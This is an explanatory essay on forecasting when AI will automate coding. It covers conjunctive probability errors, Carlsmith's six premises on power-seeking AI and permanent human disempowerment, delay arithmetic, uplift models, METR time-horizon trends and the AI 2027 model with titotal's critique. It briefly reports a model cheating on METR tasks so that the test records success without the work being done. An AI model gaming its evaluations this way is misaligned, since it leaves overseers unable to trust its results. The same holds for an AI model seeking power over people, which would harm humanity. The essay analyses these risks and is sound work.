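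Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had kept their steps general enough to cover different routes and had conditioned each one on the steps before it. Conditioning lowered some of their probabilities, because they expected governments to regulate more strictly and rivals such as Russia to become more dangerous once AGI was close. This is a fair answer for the political steps, but the software steps look weaker. If researchers have already invented the algorithms for AGI, AI research has probably gone very well, so 40% for fast learning may be too low.

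Some events require many things to happen, and a forecaster who doesn't list them can easily forget one. Yudkowsky's advice never to multiply the probabilities of several conditions therefore goes too far.

### Overestimating the whole

Psychologists have documented the opposite mistake in people who judge a series of events by feel. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. Their judgments of the series stayed too close to the probability of each event, so they overestimated the chance that all the events would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. Someone with this bias might prefer a bet that seven independent events will all happen, each with a 90% chance, to a bet on a coin toss, although the chance of all seven is 48%.

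Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made a more extreme version famous as the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate "A and B" as more likely than A alone. This is always a mistake, because every case of "A and B" is also a case of A. A detailed story about how AI takes over coding may therefore seem more likely than the bare claim that it will, even though each added detail can only lower the probability.

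Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, note that 40 years of studies have confirmed the conjunction fallacy, but that it appears in 80% or more of judgements about some events and very rarely in judgements about others. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, found signs that people use different strategies in different situations. These findings don't give forecasters a correction to apply to a date for AC.

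Bar-Hillel's subjects combined the probabilities incorrectly. Multiplying on paper fixes that mistake, but it doesn't help a forecaster whose individual percentages are too low. Bar-Hillel also found that people underestimate the chance of at least one success. This lends some support to Yudkowsky's complaint about neglected routes, since a milestone with several routes needs only one of them to work.

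### Six premises about power-seeking AI

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses the chain rule to estimate the chance of a catastrophe by 2070. The premises concern AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion, makes plans, and understands what it could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities, each conditional on the earlier premises, and got about 5%.

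Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, then asked outside reviewers, including Kokotajlo, for their own probabilities. In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment put nearly the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions. Carlsmith collected the answers in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise, if the earlier ones are true | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters (median) |
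| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers can build such AI at a feasible cost | 65% | 77% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| A safe version is much harder to build than an unsafe one that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 75% | 58% |
| Some of this AI seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 25% |
| Almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 95% | 5% |
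| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 40% |
| **Product** | 5% | 44% | 0.2% |
| **Overall estimate** | 5% | 65% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith about the first three premises, giving them a combined 42% to his 21%. They were much less confident about the last three, which concern what happens afterwards, giving them a combined 0.5% to his 25%. Someone who saw only the totals, 5% for Carlsmith and 1% for the superforecasters, might have guessed that the superforecasters expected powerful AI to arrive later than he did, when they actually expected it sooner.

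The totals themselves are much less reliable. The philosopher David Thorstad got 0.00002%, mainly because he gave one premise a probability of 0.1% and another 0.5%. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, used a version with three premises and gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% overall. He thought even this was probably too low, partly because he hadn't allowed properly for the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith got totals from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high values for his own premises, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

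He had expected the criticism about stages. He warned that people may treat premises as less connected than they are, that longer lists tend to give lower answers, and that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. He added a percentage point or two for other routes to catastrophe. He also repeated the estimate with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. The second estimate is a weak check, because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent between the two versions.

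Soares also questioned which outcome should be broken into a list of conditions. He argued that survival, rather than catastrophe, needs many things to go right. If survival required six successes, each with a 60% chance, its probability would be under 5%, and catastrophe would look almost certain. Cautious percentages therefore lower the estimate for whichever outcome the forecaster breaks into steps. A forecaster can also make almost anything look likely by listing enough alternative routes to it and giving each a middling chance.

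### Comparing the product with a direct estimate

Good Judgment's survey asked superforecasters whether the product of their probabilities differed much from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. Any forecaster can make the same comparison. Kokotajlo's two figures in the table are 21 points apart, and his review raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a concern. The gap between the superforecasters' 0.2% and 1% may mean less, because multiplying a group's medians doesn't necessarily give the median of its members' answers.

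Suppose the AC forecaster directly estimated the probability of AC at 35% before she listed her conditions. Her product is 16%, and the fallback routes bring it to 29%, so she has six percentage points to explain. A direct estimate of 10% would have contradicted the 16%, because the six conditions together are supposed to be enough for AC. She would have to add a missing condition, lower one of the percentages or raise the 10%.

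If her original forecast was 35%, she should first reread each row while imagining that the earlier ones have already come true. The threshold row is the most doubtful, and it would have to rise from 60% to 86% to justify her forecast if everything else stayed the same. If she believes 86% after imagining an AI with a 1,920-hour horizon in use, she should change the row and keep 35%. If she doesn't, and she can't name a route that she left out, she should lower her forecast to 29%.

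## How a failed condition turns into months or years

The chain rule gives the chance of AC by the end of 2028, but not how much later AC would arrive if a condition failed. The last column of the AC table, which should contain those delays, is still blank. Each delay depends on how the condition fails. A data centre that opens six months late may not delay AC at all, while a modest slowdown in a trend can delay it by more than a year.

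### Late starts

Some conditions are jobs that have to be finished before the next job can begin. Suppose a company needs both a new data centre and a new set of training tasks before it can start the training run that will produce AC. It expects the data centre in March 2028 and the tasks in July, so the run starts in July. The data centre could be up to four months late without delaying the run, a margin that project planners call slack. The training tasks have no slack because they are on the critical path, the chain of jobs that determines the finish date.

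Delay = lateness − slack (or zero, if the slack is larger)

If the data centre is three months late, the run still starts in July. If it is six months late, the run starts two months later, in September. If the training tasks are six months late, the date slips by the full six months.

The same limit applies to good news. If the tasks are ready in January instead of July, the company still has to wait for the data centre in March, so it gains four months rather than six. A forecaster who reads that a big data centre will open late or early should find out what else the company is waiting for before changing the forecast date.

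### Slower growth and higher thresholds

Most conditions in an AI forecast concern a quantity that has to grow to some level. If it doubles at a steady rate, the time it takes is:

T = *d* × log₂(target / present)

Here *d* is the doubling time, and the logarithm is the number of doublings needed to get from the present level to the target. In the AC example, growing from 60 hours to 1,920 takes five doublings, or 24 months at 4.8 months each.

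If the doubling time turns out to be eight months, the five doublings take 40 months. The horizon then reaches 1,920 hours in April 2030 instead of December 2028, a 16-month delay for the measured trend, unless one of the fallback routes reaches that level sooner. Each doubling takes 3.2 months longer, so if growth slows only after the first two doublings, the remaining three add 9.6 months. A temporary slowdown causes a shorter delay. In one year at the slower rate, the horizon doubles 1.5 times instead of 2.5, and making up the missing doubling takes 4.8 months once growth recovers.

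Each doubling of the threshold delays AC by one doubling time. If AC requires 3,840 hours rather than 1,920, it arrives 4.8 months later. If it requires only 480, it arrives 9.6 months earlier. The doubling time itself matters much more, since AC would arrive 24 months later if the doubling time were twice as long.

Forecasters have revised their doubling times in both directions. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's cut was one of several reasons his median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. If ten doublings remained, shortening each by 1.5 months would bring the forecast date forward by 15 months.

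In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues for a slower rate. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research work, where the horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Four months at one company is a short record for estimating a doubling time. But AC depends on real work, so if the horizon grows more slowly there, the formula should use that slower rate.

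### The three-parameter uplift model

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published a model of AC that needs just three numbers. It assumes that coding uplift minus one, the extra speed engineers get from AI, grows exponentially. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives Kokotajlo's median for each input:

- Present uplift is 2, so the extra speed is 1.
- The extra speed doubles every five months.
- AC corresponds to an uplift of 20, or an extra speed of 19.

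Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes 21.2 months, which runs from the post's date of 16 August 2026 to late May 2028. This date comes from one run on median inputs and is not the median of a distribution. Kokotajlo's overall median, which also drew on other methods, was November 2027.

The five-month doubling time is based on surveys of Anthropic's staff. They reported an uplift of 1.25 with a model released in September 2025 and 4 with Claude Mythos Preview about seven months later. The extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1, grew twelvefold from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But Mythos Preview was unusually good for its release date, and correcting for that gives about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then raised the estimate to five months, partly because Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt both thought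 growth was slower.

The estimate could still be right even if the staff exaggerate. If they always report three times the extra speed they really get, a twelvefold rise in what they report is still a twelvefold rise in the real figure. A bigger worry is that the two surveys aren't quite comparable. The first figure is a median from 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean, a kind of average that suits ratios.

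The threshold is also uncertain. The AI Futures Project's full model puts AC at an uplift of 32, but the project's forecasters expected the true figure to be lower, because the model leaves out the possibility of using AI for coding tasks that it does less efficiently than a human would.

The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Doublings needed | Months from August 2026 | AC arrives | Change |
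| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.25 | 21.2 | May 2028 | |
| Doubling time 3.6 months | 4.25 | 15.3 | November 2027 | 6 months earlier |
| Doubling time 7 months | 4.25 | 29.7 | February 2029 | 8.5 months later |
| Present uplift 4 | 2.66 | 13.3 | September 2027 | 8 months earlier |
| Present uplift 1.2 | 6.57 | 32.9 | May 2029 | 11.6 months later |
| Threshold 10 | 3.17 | 15.8 | December 2027 | 5.4 months earlier |
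| Threshold 32 | 4.95 | 24.8 | September 2028 | 3.5 months later |

One extra month of doubling time delays AC by 4.25 months, because each of the 4.25 doublings takes a month longer. Zvi similarly warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in how fast things accelerate can greatly change when they happen.

Even a change in present uplift from 1.2 to 2 moves the date by almost a year. The model uses only the extra speed, which is 0.2 in one case and 1 in the other, and that fivefold growth takes 2.3 doublings. The 1.2 is the upper figure from the METR study, whose estimate METR itself considered too low. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which makes it hard to measure uplift from the time each task takes. The figure of 4 is an estimate by Anthropic staff. Changing present uplift from 1.2 to 4 moves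 the date by almost 20 months, more than changing the doubling time from 3.6 to 7 months does.

The 12-fold productivity that Anthropic's staff reported to METR that autumn would move AC much earlier, to early 2027. Starting from an uplift of 12 in October 2026, the extra speed (uplift minus 1) needs only 0.8 of a doubling for the uplift to reach 20. The reports are weak evidence, and they cover all work rather than just coding. But according to The Indian Express, the figure was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with an older model. The extra speed had therefore risen from about 5 to 11, a little more than one doubling. This is fairly close to the model's assumed rate of growth, even though the level is far above Kokotajlo's.

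Two failures together can delay the date by more than the sum of their separate delays. With a present uplift of 1.2 and a doubling time of seven months, AC arrives in June 2030, almost 25 months late, while the separate delays add up to 20 months. The combined delay is larger because the longer doubling time also applies to the extra doublings.

Evidence can also change several inputs at once. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, on software engineering, describes several models in a row that beat the author's expectations, after a year in which METR's horizon had doubled roughly every 3.5 months. Someone who had underestimated all of those models would have good reason to raise their estimates of both current ability and its growth rate. In that case, changing one input at a time understates how far the date should move.

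### When the expected acceleration doesn't come

The formula for steady growth doesn't work for a forecast that relies on AI speeding up AI research, because the doubling time is supposed to shrink. It helps to measure the remaining distance in years of progress at the normal pace.

Suppose a forecaster expects progress to run at the normal pace in the first year, twice that in the second and four times in the third. That adds up to three years of normal progress by the end of year two and seven by the end of year three. If the acceleration never comes, a milestone that needs three years of normal progress arrives one year late, at the end of year three, and one that needs seven arrives four years late. If the pace doubles in the second year but then stays at that level, the second milestone arrives at the end of year four, only one year late.

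Losing this feedback therefore delays distant milestones much more than near ones. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, the new version put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. A significant part of the change came from assuming smaller speedups before coding is fully automated.

Later evidence points the other way. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its old pace, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Progress that would have taken two years at the old pace would take 12 months at twice that pace, 18.5 months at 1.3 times and eight months at 3 times. Outsiders can't easily narrow that range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

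It is also uncertain whether the pace will keep rising. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates by simple extrapolation that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but did not work on its assessment. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation, and Infobae reports that METR had no confidence in its conclusion about them.

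Lifland and colleagues forecast SAR with and without further acceleration. Extrapolating the recent rate of progress in a straight line, with no further speedup from automation, gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the inputs. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. Further acceleration accounts for only part of this gap of five to seven months, because the restricted runs also tend to start with better research taste. The gap is probably this small because SAR is already close in both calculations. Neither calculation estimates what would happen if the acceleration Anthropic has already achieved were reversed.

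### A block with no known way round

A trend can also stop short of the target. The formula then gives no date, however long the forecaster waits.

In the uplift model, this could happen without the extrapolation showing it. Suppose human engineers still have to do 5% of the coding work themselves. If AI did the other 95% instantly, the staff would work 20 times as fast. That is Kokotajlo's threshold for AC, but a company that dismissed its engineers at that point would produce no finished software. A reader raised this objection in the comments on the August post, arguing that evidence of AI working independently should count for much more than evidence of faster human coders.

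The project's full model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. The share of tasks it can do follows an S-shaped curve, which the modellers set to level off above 100% so that AI passes 100% at some point. If the curve levelled off at 100% or below, some important tasks would always remain for humans and AC would never arrive. The AI Futures Project considers that unrealistic. It may well be right, but today's uplift figures can't settle the question, because a curve that stops at 97% and one that reaches 100% look much the same while AI is doing half the work.

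To convert a block into a delay, the forecaster has to estimate how long researchers would take to find a way round it. If they have a 20% chance of succeeding each year, the median wait is 3.1 years. At 10% a year, it is 6.6 years. If there is also a 30% chance that no solution exists, the median wait at 20% a year rises from 3.1 years to 5.6. Any work that can start only after the breakthrough adds to the delay. These annual chances are usually guesses, so a range such as "three to seven years" reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure.

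A bottleneck may also slow growth without stopping it. Brendan Halstead, one of the August forecasters, thought AC might not arrive until AI's "epistemics and alignment" improved, meaning roughly whether it reasons well and does what its users want. Past uplift figures already reflect weaknesses in these areas, but if epistemics and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill, they will limit uplift more over time. If the last two doublings took ten months each instead of five, AC would arrive ten months later.

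### When every condition has to be met

Even if no condition fails outright, a forecast can be too early because its author combined several dates incorrectly. If AC needs two things, it can't arrive before the later of them.

MPUG, a project-management website, gives the example of a task that can't start until two others have finished, each of which is equally likely to take any whole number of days from one to six. Each takes 3.5 days on average, but the later of the two takes about 4.5. Each has a 50% chance of finishing within three days, and the chance that both do is 25%.

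Suppose an AI forecast requires several independent conditions, and the date of each follows a bell curve with a median of January 2028 and a standard deviation of one year. With two conditions, there is a 25% chance that both have come true by January 2028, and the median date for the pair is about 6.5 months later. With three conditions, the chance falls to 12.5%, and the median date is about ten months after January 2028. If the standard deviation is two years, these delays double.

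Planners call this merge bias because it appears where parallel chains of work merge. It is a well-known weakness of the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT), a planning method from the late 1950s. PERT adds up the expected durations along the longest chain and largely ignores the other chains. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes a real project in which a manager using PERT would have thought the chances of finishing on time were very good when they were very poor. The bias is worst when the chains have similar expected lengths and very uncertain durations, as they do in most lists of conditions for AC. The Project Management Institute's *Project schedule risk analysis* advises against using PERT to analyse risk in any schedule with more than one parallel path.

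The bias is smaller when one condition is expected well before the other. If their median dates are January 2028 and January 2029, the median date for meeting both is only about two months after the later one. *PERT Completion Times Revisited* explains that it would still be wrong to ignore the earlier condition, because chains of tasks that are nearly critical at the start can become critical once work is under way.

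Correlation reduces the bias too. If two conditions always come true together, for example because both depend on the same shipment of chips, the joint median doesn't move. With a correlation of 0.5, it moves by just under five months. Many conditions in AI forecasts share causes, so treating them as independent will usually exaggerate the delay.

GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, guidance from the US Congress's audit office, calls this effect one of the most important reasons to analyse the risks in a schedule. In *Path Convergence*, GAO recommends checking whether any activity that depends on many others needs all of them. Forecasters can check their conditions in the same way. If either of two independent routes would be enough for AC, it arrives on the earlier of their two dates, and the median in the example above moves 6.5 months earlier instead of later.

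Estimates of the same event need different treatment. The August update used three methods to predict AC, based on coding uplift, company revenue and time horizons. The forecasters gave each method a weight and combined the resulting distributions into a mixture. AC doesn't have to wait for the latest of the three predictions, since at most one of them can be right.

### A condition that may or may not hold

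A mixture is also the right way to handle a doubtful condition. The forecaster writes one distribution for if the condition holds and another for if it fails, then weights each by the probability of its case.

Halstead did this for the time between AC and TED-AI. He worried that real AI research contains slow steps that the model leaves out, so he gave each simulation a 25% chance of having a six-month minimum. With that minimum, a four-month gap became six months, while a one-year gap stayed the same. The model also leaves out AI speeding up hardware research, which could shorten the gap, so he gave each simulation a maximum of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability.

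The effect on a median can be surprisingly small. Suppose AC arrives around the start of 2028 if a condition holds, with a standard deviation of one year, and around the start of 2032 if it fails, with a standard deviation of two years. The second distribution is wider because later dates are usually less certain. An AI Futures Project forecaster told a reader that evidence for longer timelines might make the group less confident, partly because computing power and staff numbers are expected to grow more slowly later on, which spreads the probability over more years.

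| Chance that the condition holds | Median | Mean | 90% chance of AC by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | January 2028 | January 2028 | April 2029 |
| 90% | February 2028 | May 2028 | January 2030 |
| 70% | July 2028 | March 2029 | November 2032 |
| 50% | May 2029 | January 2030 | September 2033 |
| 30% | November 2030 | October 2030 | February 2034 |

Failure delays AC by four years, but a 30% chance of failure moves the median by only six months. It moves the mean by 14 months, because the mean counts the full length of the delay. The median depends only on how much probability lies on each side of it, so once most of the failure cases are later than the median, making them even later has almost no effect. If failure meant that AC never arrived, the median with a 70% chance of success would still be July 2028, less than a month later than with the four-year delay.

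The median also moves unevenly. Lowering the probability from 100% to 90% moves it by less than two months, but lowering it from 50% to 40% moves it by almost ten months. Around 50%, the median falls in the gap between the two groups of dates, where few outcomes are likely, so a small change in probability moves it a long way. A forecaster near 50% may therefore change her date by most of a year after a fairly small change of mind, while one who has just discovered a serious risk of delay may hardly change hers.

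Anyone planning around a deadline needs to know the chance of missing it. If the condition is certain to hold, there is about a 0.1% chance that AC hasn't arrived by the end of 2030. If the condition has a 70% chance of holding, the chance of missing that deadline rises to 21%, although the median is still in 2028.

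## Assumptions about the trend: starting point, speed and curvature

The AC table's measured-trend row and many published forecasts rely on METR's time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's test the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. To get a date from the trend in these horizons, a forecaster has to assume how long the horizon is now, how quickly it doubles, and whether the doubling time will change. She also has to assume that success on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work.

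### How long the horizon is now

In March 2026, METR corrected its calculations and cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it delays a forecast by about 1.3 months if horizons double every four months.

The human times are a larger source of error. METR takes the average time of the people who succeeded at a task and treats it as the task's exact length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without that simplification. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would bring a date forward by about two months at most. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the date by almost five months.

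The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all the horizons equally doesn't change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR's longest tasks went to its most skilled testers, which would change the slope. The times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks, so the horizons of recent models would be too low and the true doubling time would be shorter than the estimate.

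Horizon estimates have also become less precise as models have improved. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than 14 months of progress. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR had few very long tasks, that many of the human completion times for those tasks were guesses, and that the best models could already complete most of the tasks in the test.

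For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon depended on how METR scored cheating, where a model gets the test to record a success without doing the task as intended. The horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, a range equal to about 18 months of progress on the trend. More test runs wouldn't settle which figure to use. An AI that cheats on its coding work isn't doing what the human engineers would do, so the lowest figure seems the safest starting point for AC. It would be too low if the model could have done some of the tasks it cheated on honestly and developers can easily train it to do so.

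### How quickly it doubles

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and recalculated the trend. The doubling time depended on which models METR included. The table applies each doubling time to the AC example, where the horizon has to grow from 60 hours at the end of 2026 to 1,920 hours.

| Models included | Doubling time | Time for five doublings | Horizon reaches 1,920 hours |
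| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 32 months | September 2029 |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 21.5 months | October 2028 |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 14.6 months | March 2028 |

The choice of starting year moves the date by almost 18 months and decides whether the condition holds by December 2028.

Neither the long series nor the short one is clearly better. METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the 196-day figure combines old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new ones for later models. The combined trend is slightly less straight than the original, as one would expect if the pace had changed. The series from 2024 reflects current methods but contains fewer models, so one unusual release can change it a lot. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that METR has limited capacity and may skip some releases.

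A forecaster who uses the recent pace should have a reason to think it will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold a year before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and reward) would take up a sizable share of spending on computing power. While that share is small, a company can do ten times as much reinforcement learning without buying many more chips, but once the share is large, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's total computing power.

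That slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that METR's latest doubling time was about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could do tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, 1,920 hours is 5.6 doublings away, and at that rate the horizon reaches it around July 2028. If growth fell back to threefold a year after two more doublings, the horizon would reach 1,920 hours about 14 months later.

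Cotra's forecast is a useful test of how to combine the two rates. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and gave a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March she thought the forecast was much too conservative. A horizon of a working week in November would be near the top of her range. METR had changed its tasks again by then, so the comparison is loose, but her forecast moved too little from the long-run rate towards the recent one that year.

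### When each doubling takes less time

Superexponential growth, where each doubling takes less time than the one before, can bring a distant date much closer. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the time for *n* doublings is:

T = *d* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

If *d* is four months, the first three doublings take 4, 3.6 and 3.24 months. All the doublings together can never take more than 10*d*, or 40 months, so the horizon passes any finite length before then. The table shows how many months are needed with different reductions per doubling.

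| Doublings needed | Steady growth | 5% less each time | 10% less each time | 15% less each time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 15 |
| 10 | 40 | 32 | 26 | 21 |
| 20 | 80 | 51 | 35 | 26 |
| 40 | 160 | 70 | 39 | 27 |
| No limit | Never | 80 | 40 | 27 |

A 10% reduction brings the date forward by less than four months when only five doublings are left, as in the AC example, and by almost four years when 20 are left. A forecaster can therefore largely ignore curvature if they expect AC at a horizon of a few months, but not if they expect it at hundreds of years.

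Curvature also makes an error in the threshold matter less. Going from 20 doublings to 40 raises the threshold about a millionfold. This adds 80 months under steady growth, but only about four if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The size of that reduction matters more than the threshold. Changing it from 5% to 15% halves the time for 20 doublings, and the two values are hard to tell apart using past data.

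### The original AI 2027 model

The timelines model published with AI 2027 in April 2025 forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, a more demanding milestone that the AI Futures Project used before AC. The simpler of its two methods extended METR's trend in the time horizon at 80% success, starting from 15 minutes and doubling about every 4.5 months. It gave roughly 45% probability to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, about the same to growth with a constant doubling time, and 10% to slowing growth. The modellers then added a few months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and sped up the whole timeline to account for AI helping with its own development.

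Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, a high figure that he chose partly because METR's tasks are easier than real work. Nikola Jurkovic, the other main forecaster, thought 1.5 months would be enough. Assuming 2,000 working hours in a year, Lifland's threshold was about 16 doublings away and Jurkovic's about ten. Under steady growth, that difference would separate their dates by 28 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the gap shrinks to less than eight months, before counting any help from AI. The two forecasters could therefore give similar dates even though their thresholds differed by a factor of 80, largely because they shared an assumption about the shape of the curve.

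The second method, which the forecasters preferred, started from the date when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. It then extended the horizon to a lower threshold than the first method did, and added time for AI to close several other gaps, such as learning to work on large and complicated codebases. Curvature mattered less here because the horizon had to double fewer times.

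### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the model after going through its code. titotal objected that the 10% reduction had no uncertainty range, although it was among the most influential numbers in the model, and that the superexponential curve reached an infinite horizon after 45 months wherever it started. A Reddit user had rerun the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, with a median of 2035.

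titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it matched the past. According to this test, AI progress in early 2025 would have been about two thirds faster than in 2022 because of help from AI. Jurkovic's own estimate of that help was 3% to 30%. Once the model included this speedup, its superexponential curve also missed METR's historical horizons.

To test how much the data supported this curve, titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's 11 data points. Both had three parameters and fitted about equally well, but one predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each defensible depending on which data points one trusts. Their dates for the superhuman coder ranged from within a year to never.

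The other complaints were about presentation. The modellers had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used their own estimates of when AI would match the best humans, which differed from the fit. A widely shared graph of the AI 2027 trend didn't come from the model.

### The reply and the corrections

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding errors, and in a detailed reply the AI Futures Project later traced the bad match with the past largely to a bug in how the speedup from AI grew. The speedup was meant to rise from 1.1 to 8.5 by the time of the superhuman coder. The code interpolated between those two numbers, which gave a speedup of 3.06 at the halfway point. Lifland had intended to interpolate the extra speed, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a total speedup of 1.87. The bug overstated the speedup in the early years, and fixing it made the median date about nine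 months later.

Peter Johnson, another outsider who read the code, had found further problems. Correcting everything the two critics pointed out, and making some smaller improvements, moved the median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The project regarded this as normal for a young field and still thought 2027 was plausible. But the 27-month delay is larger than most of the disagreements between forecasters about the inputs.

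After the fix, the superexponential version matched METR's past horizons much better and the steady version matched them worse. The project admitted that this was partly luck, because it hadn't tested the model against past data before publishing. It also agreed with titotal that many curves fit the data.

The project gave a more substantial answer to the nanosecond test, arguing that the doubling time should depend on how capable the AI is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. If each doubling is still 10% shorter than the last and the doubling time is 4.5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years. The test does show that people experimenting with the model can get absurd results if they change one input on its own.

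The project apologised for the graph, which readers had been using to judge the forecast, and found that it contained a bug of its own that made the horizon grow too fast in 2025. In tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion of GPT-5's results, a commenter noted that the graph's line reached four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 managed 25 minutes. The commenter took this as strong evidence against superexponential growth. Claude Opus 4.5 managed only 27 minutes late that year, so the line was far too high. But Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026, a few months behind the line. A forecaster who had abandoned the curve in late 2025 would have had to reconsider within months.

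### Whether growth will keep speeding up

The AI Futures Project gives two arguments for curvature that don't depend on recent data. First, METR measures a task's length by how long people take, so an AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become superexponential before such an AI existed. Second, going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require a lot of new specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires more of the same planning and error-correction.

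titotal replied that near the end of the curve the horizon would rise from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks. That is too little time to add many chips or train a new model, so it's unclear what would cause the improvement. The objection applies before that extreme point too. At Lifland's ten-year threshold, with the original inputs, a doubling takes less than four weeks.

The argument from infinite horizons also doesn't establish when growth would speed up. Growth might stay steady until the horizon reaches several years, in which case curvature would bring AC forward only a little. Lifland expected the curvature to become noticeable at horizons of weeks to months, but he called this an intuition and weak evidence. AI could also shorten the doubling times by speeding up its own development, an effect the model counts separately.

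The measurements so far don't settle whether the doubling time is shrinking. Between late 2025 and November 2026, the longest horizon rose from about five hours to about 40, or three doublings. If each doubling had cut the doubling time by 10%, the three together would have cut it by 27%, for example from four months to 2.9. With confidence intervals as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, METR's data can't reliably show a change of five weeks.

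The December 2025 version of the model used a median reduction of 8% per doubling, measured in effective compute rather than months. A forum reader reported that the model gave AC in 2042 when they removed the curvature. This is one person's result, but if it is right, curvature is one of the assumptions that most affect the forecast.

The forecasters' own figures allow a rough check. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 27 minutes in late 2025, and reaching ten years from there takes 15.4 doublings. Kokotajlo's doubling time was then 5.5 months. If each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches ten years around January 2030, close to his AC median of late 2029. If the doubling time stays at 5.5 months, it takes until the end of 2032, so curvature moves the date by about three years in this calculation. Using METR's steady doubling time of seven months instead adds only about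 two more years, giving late 2034.

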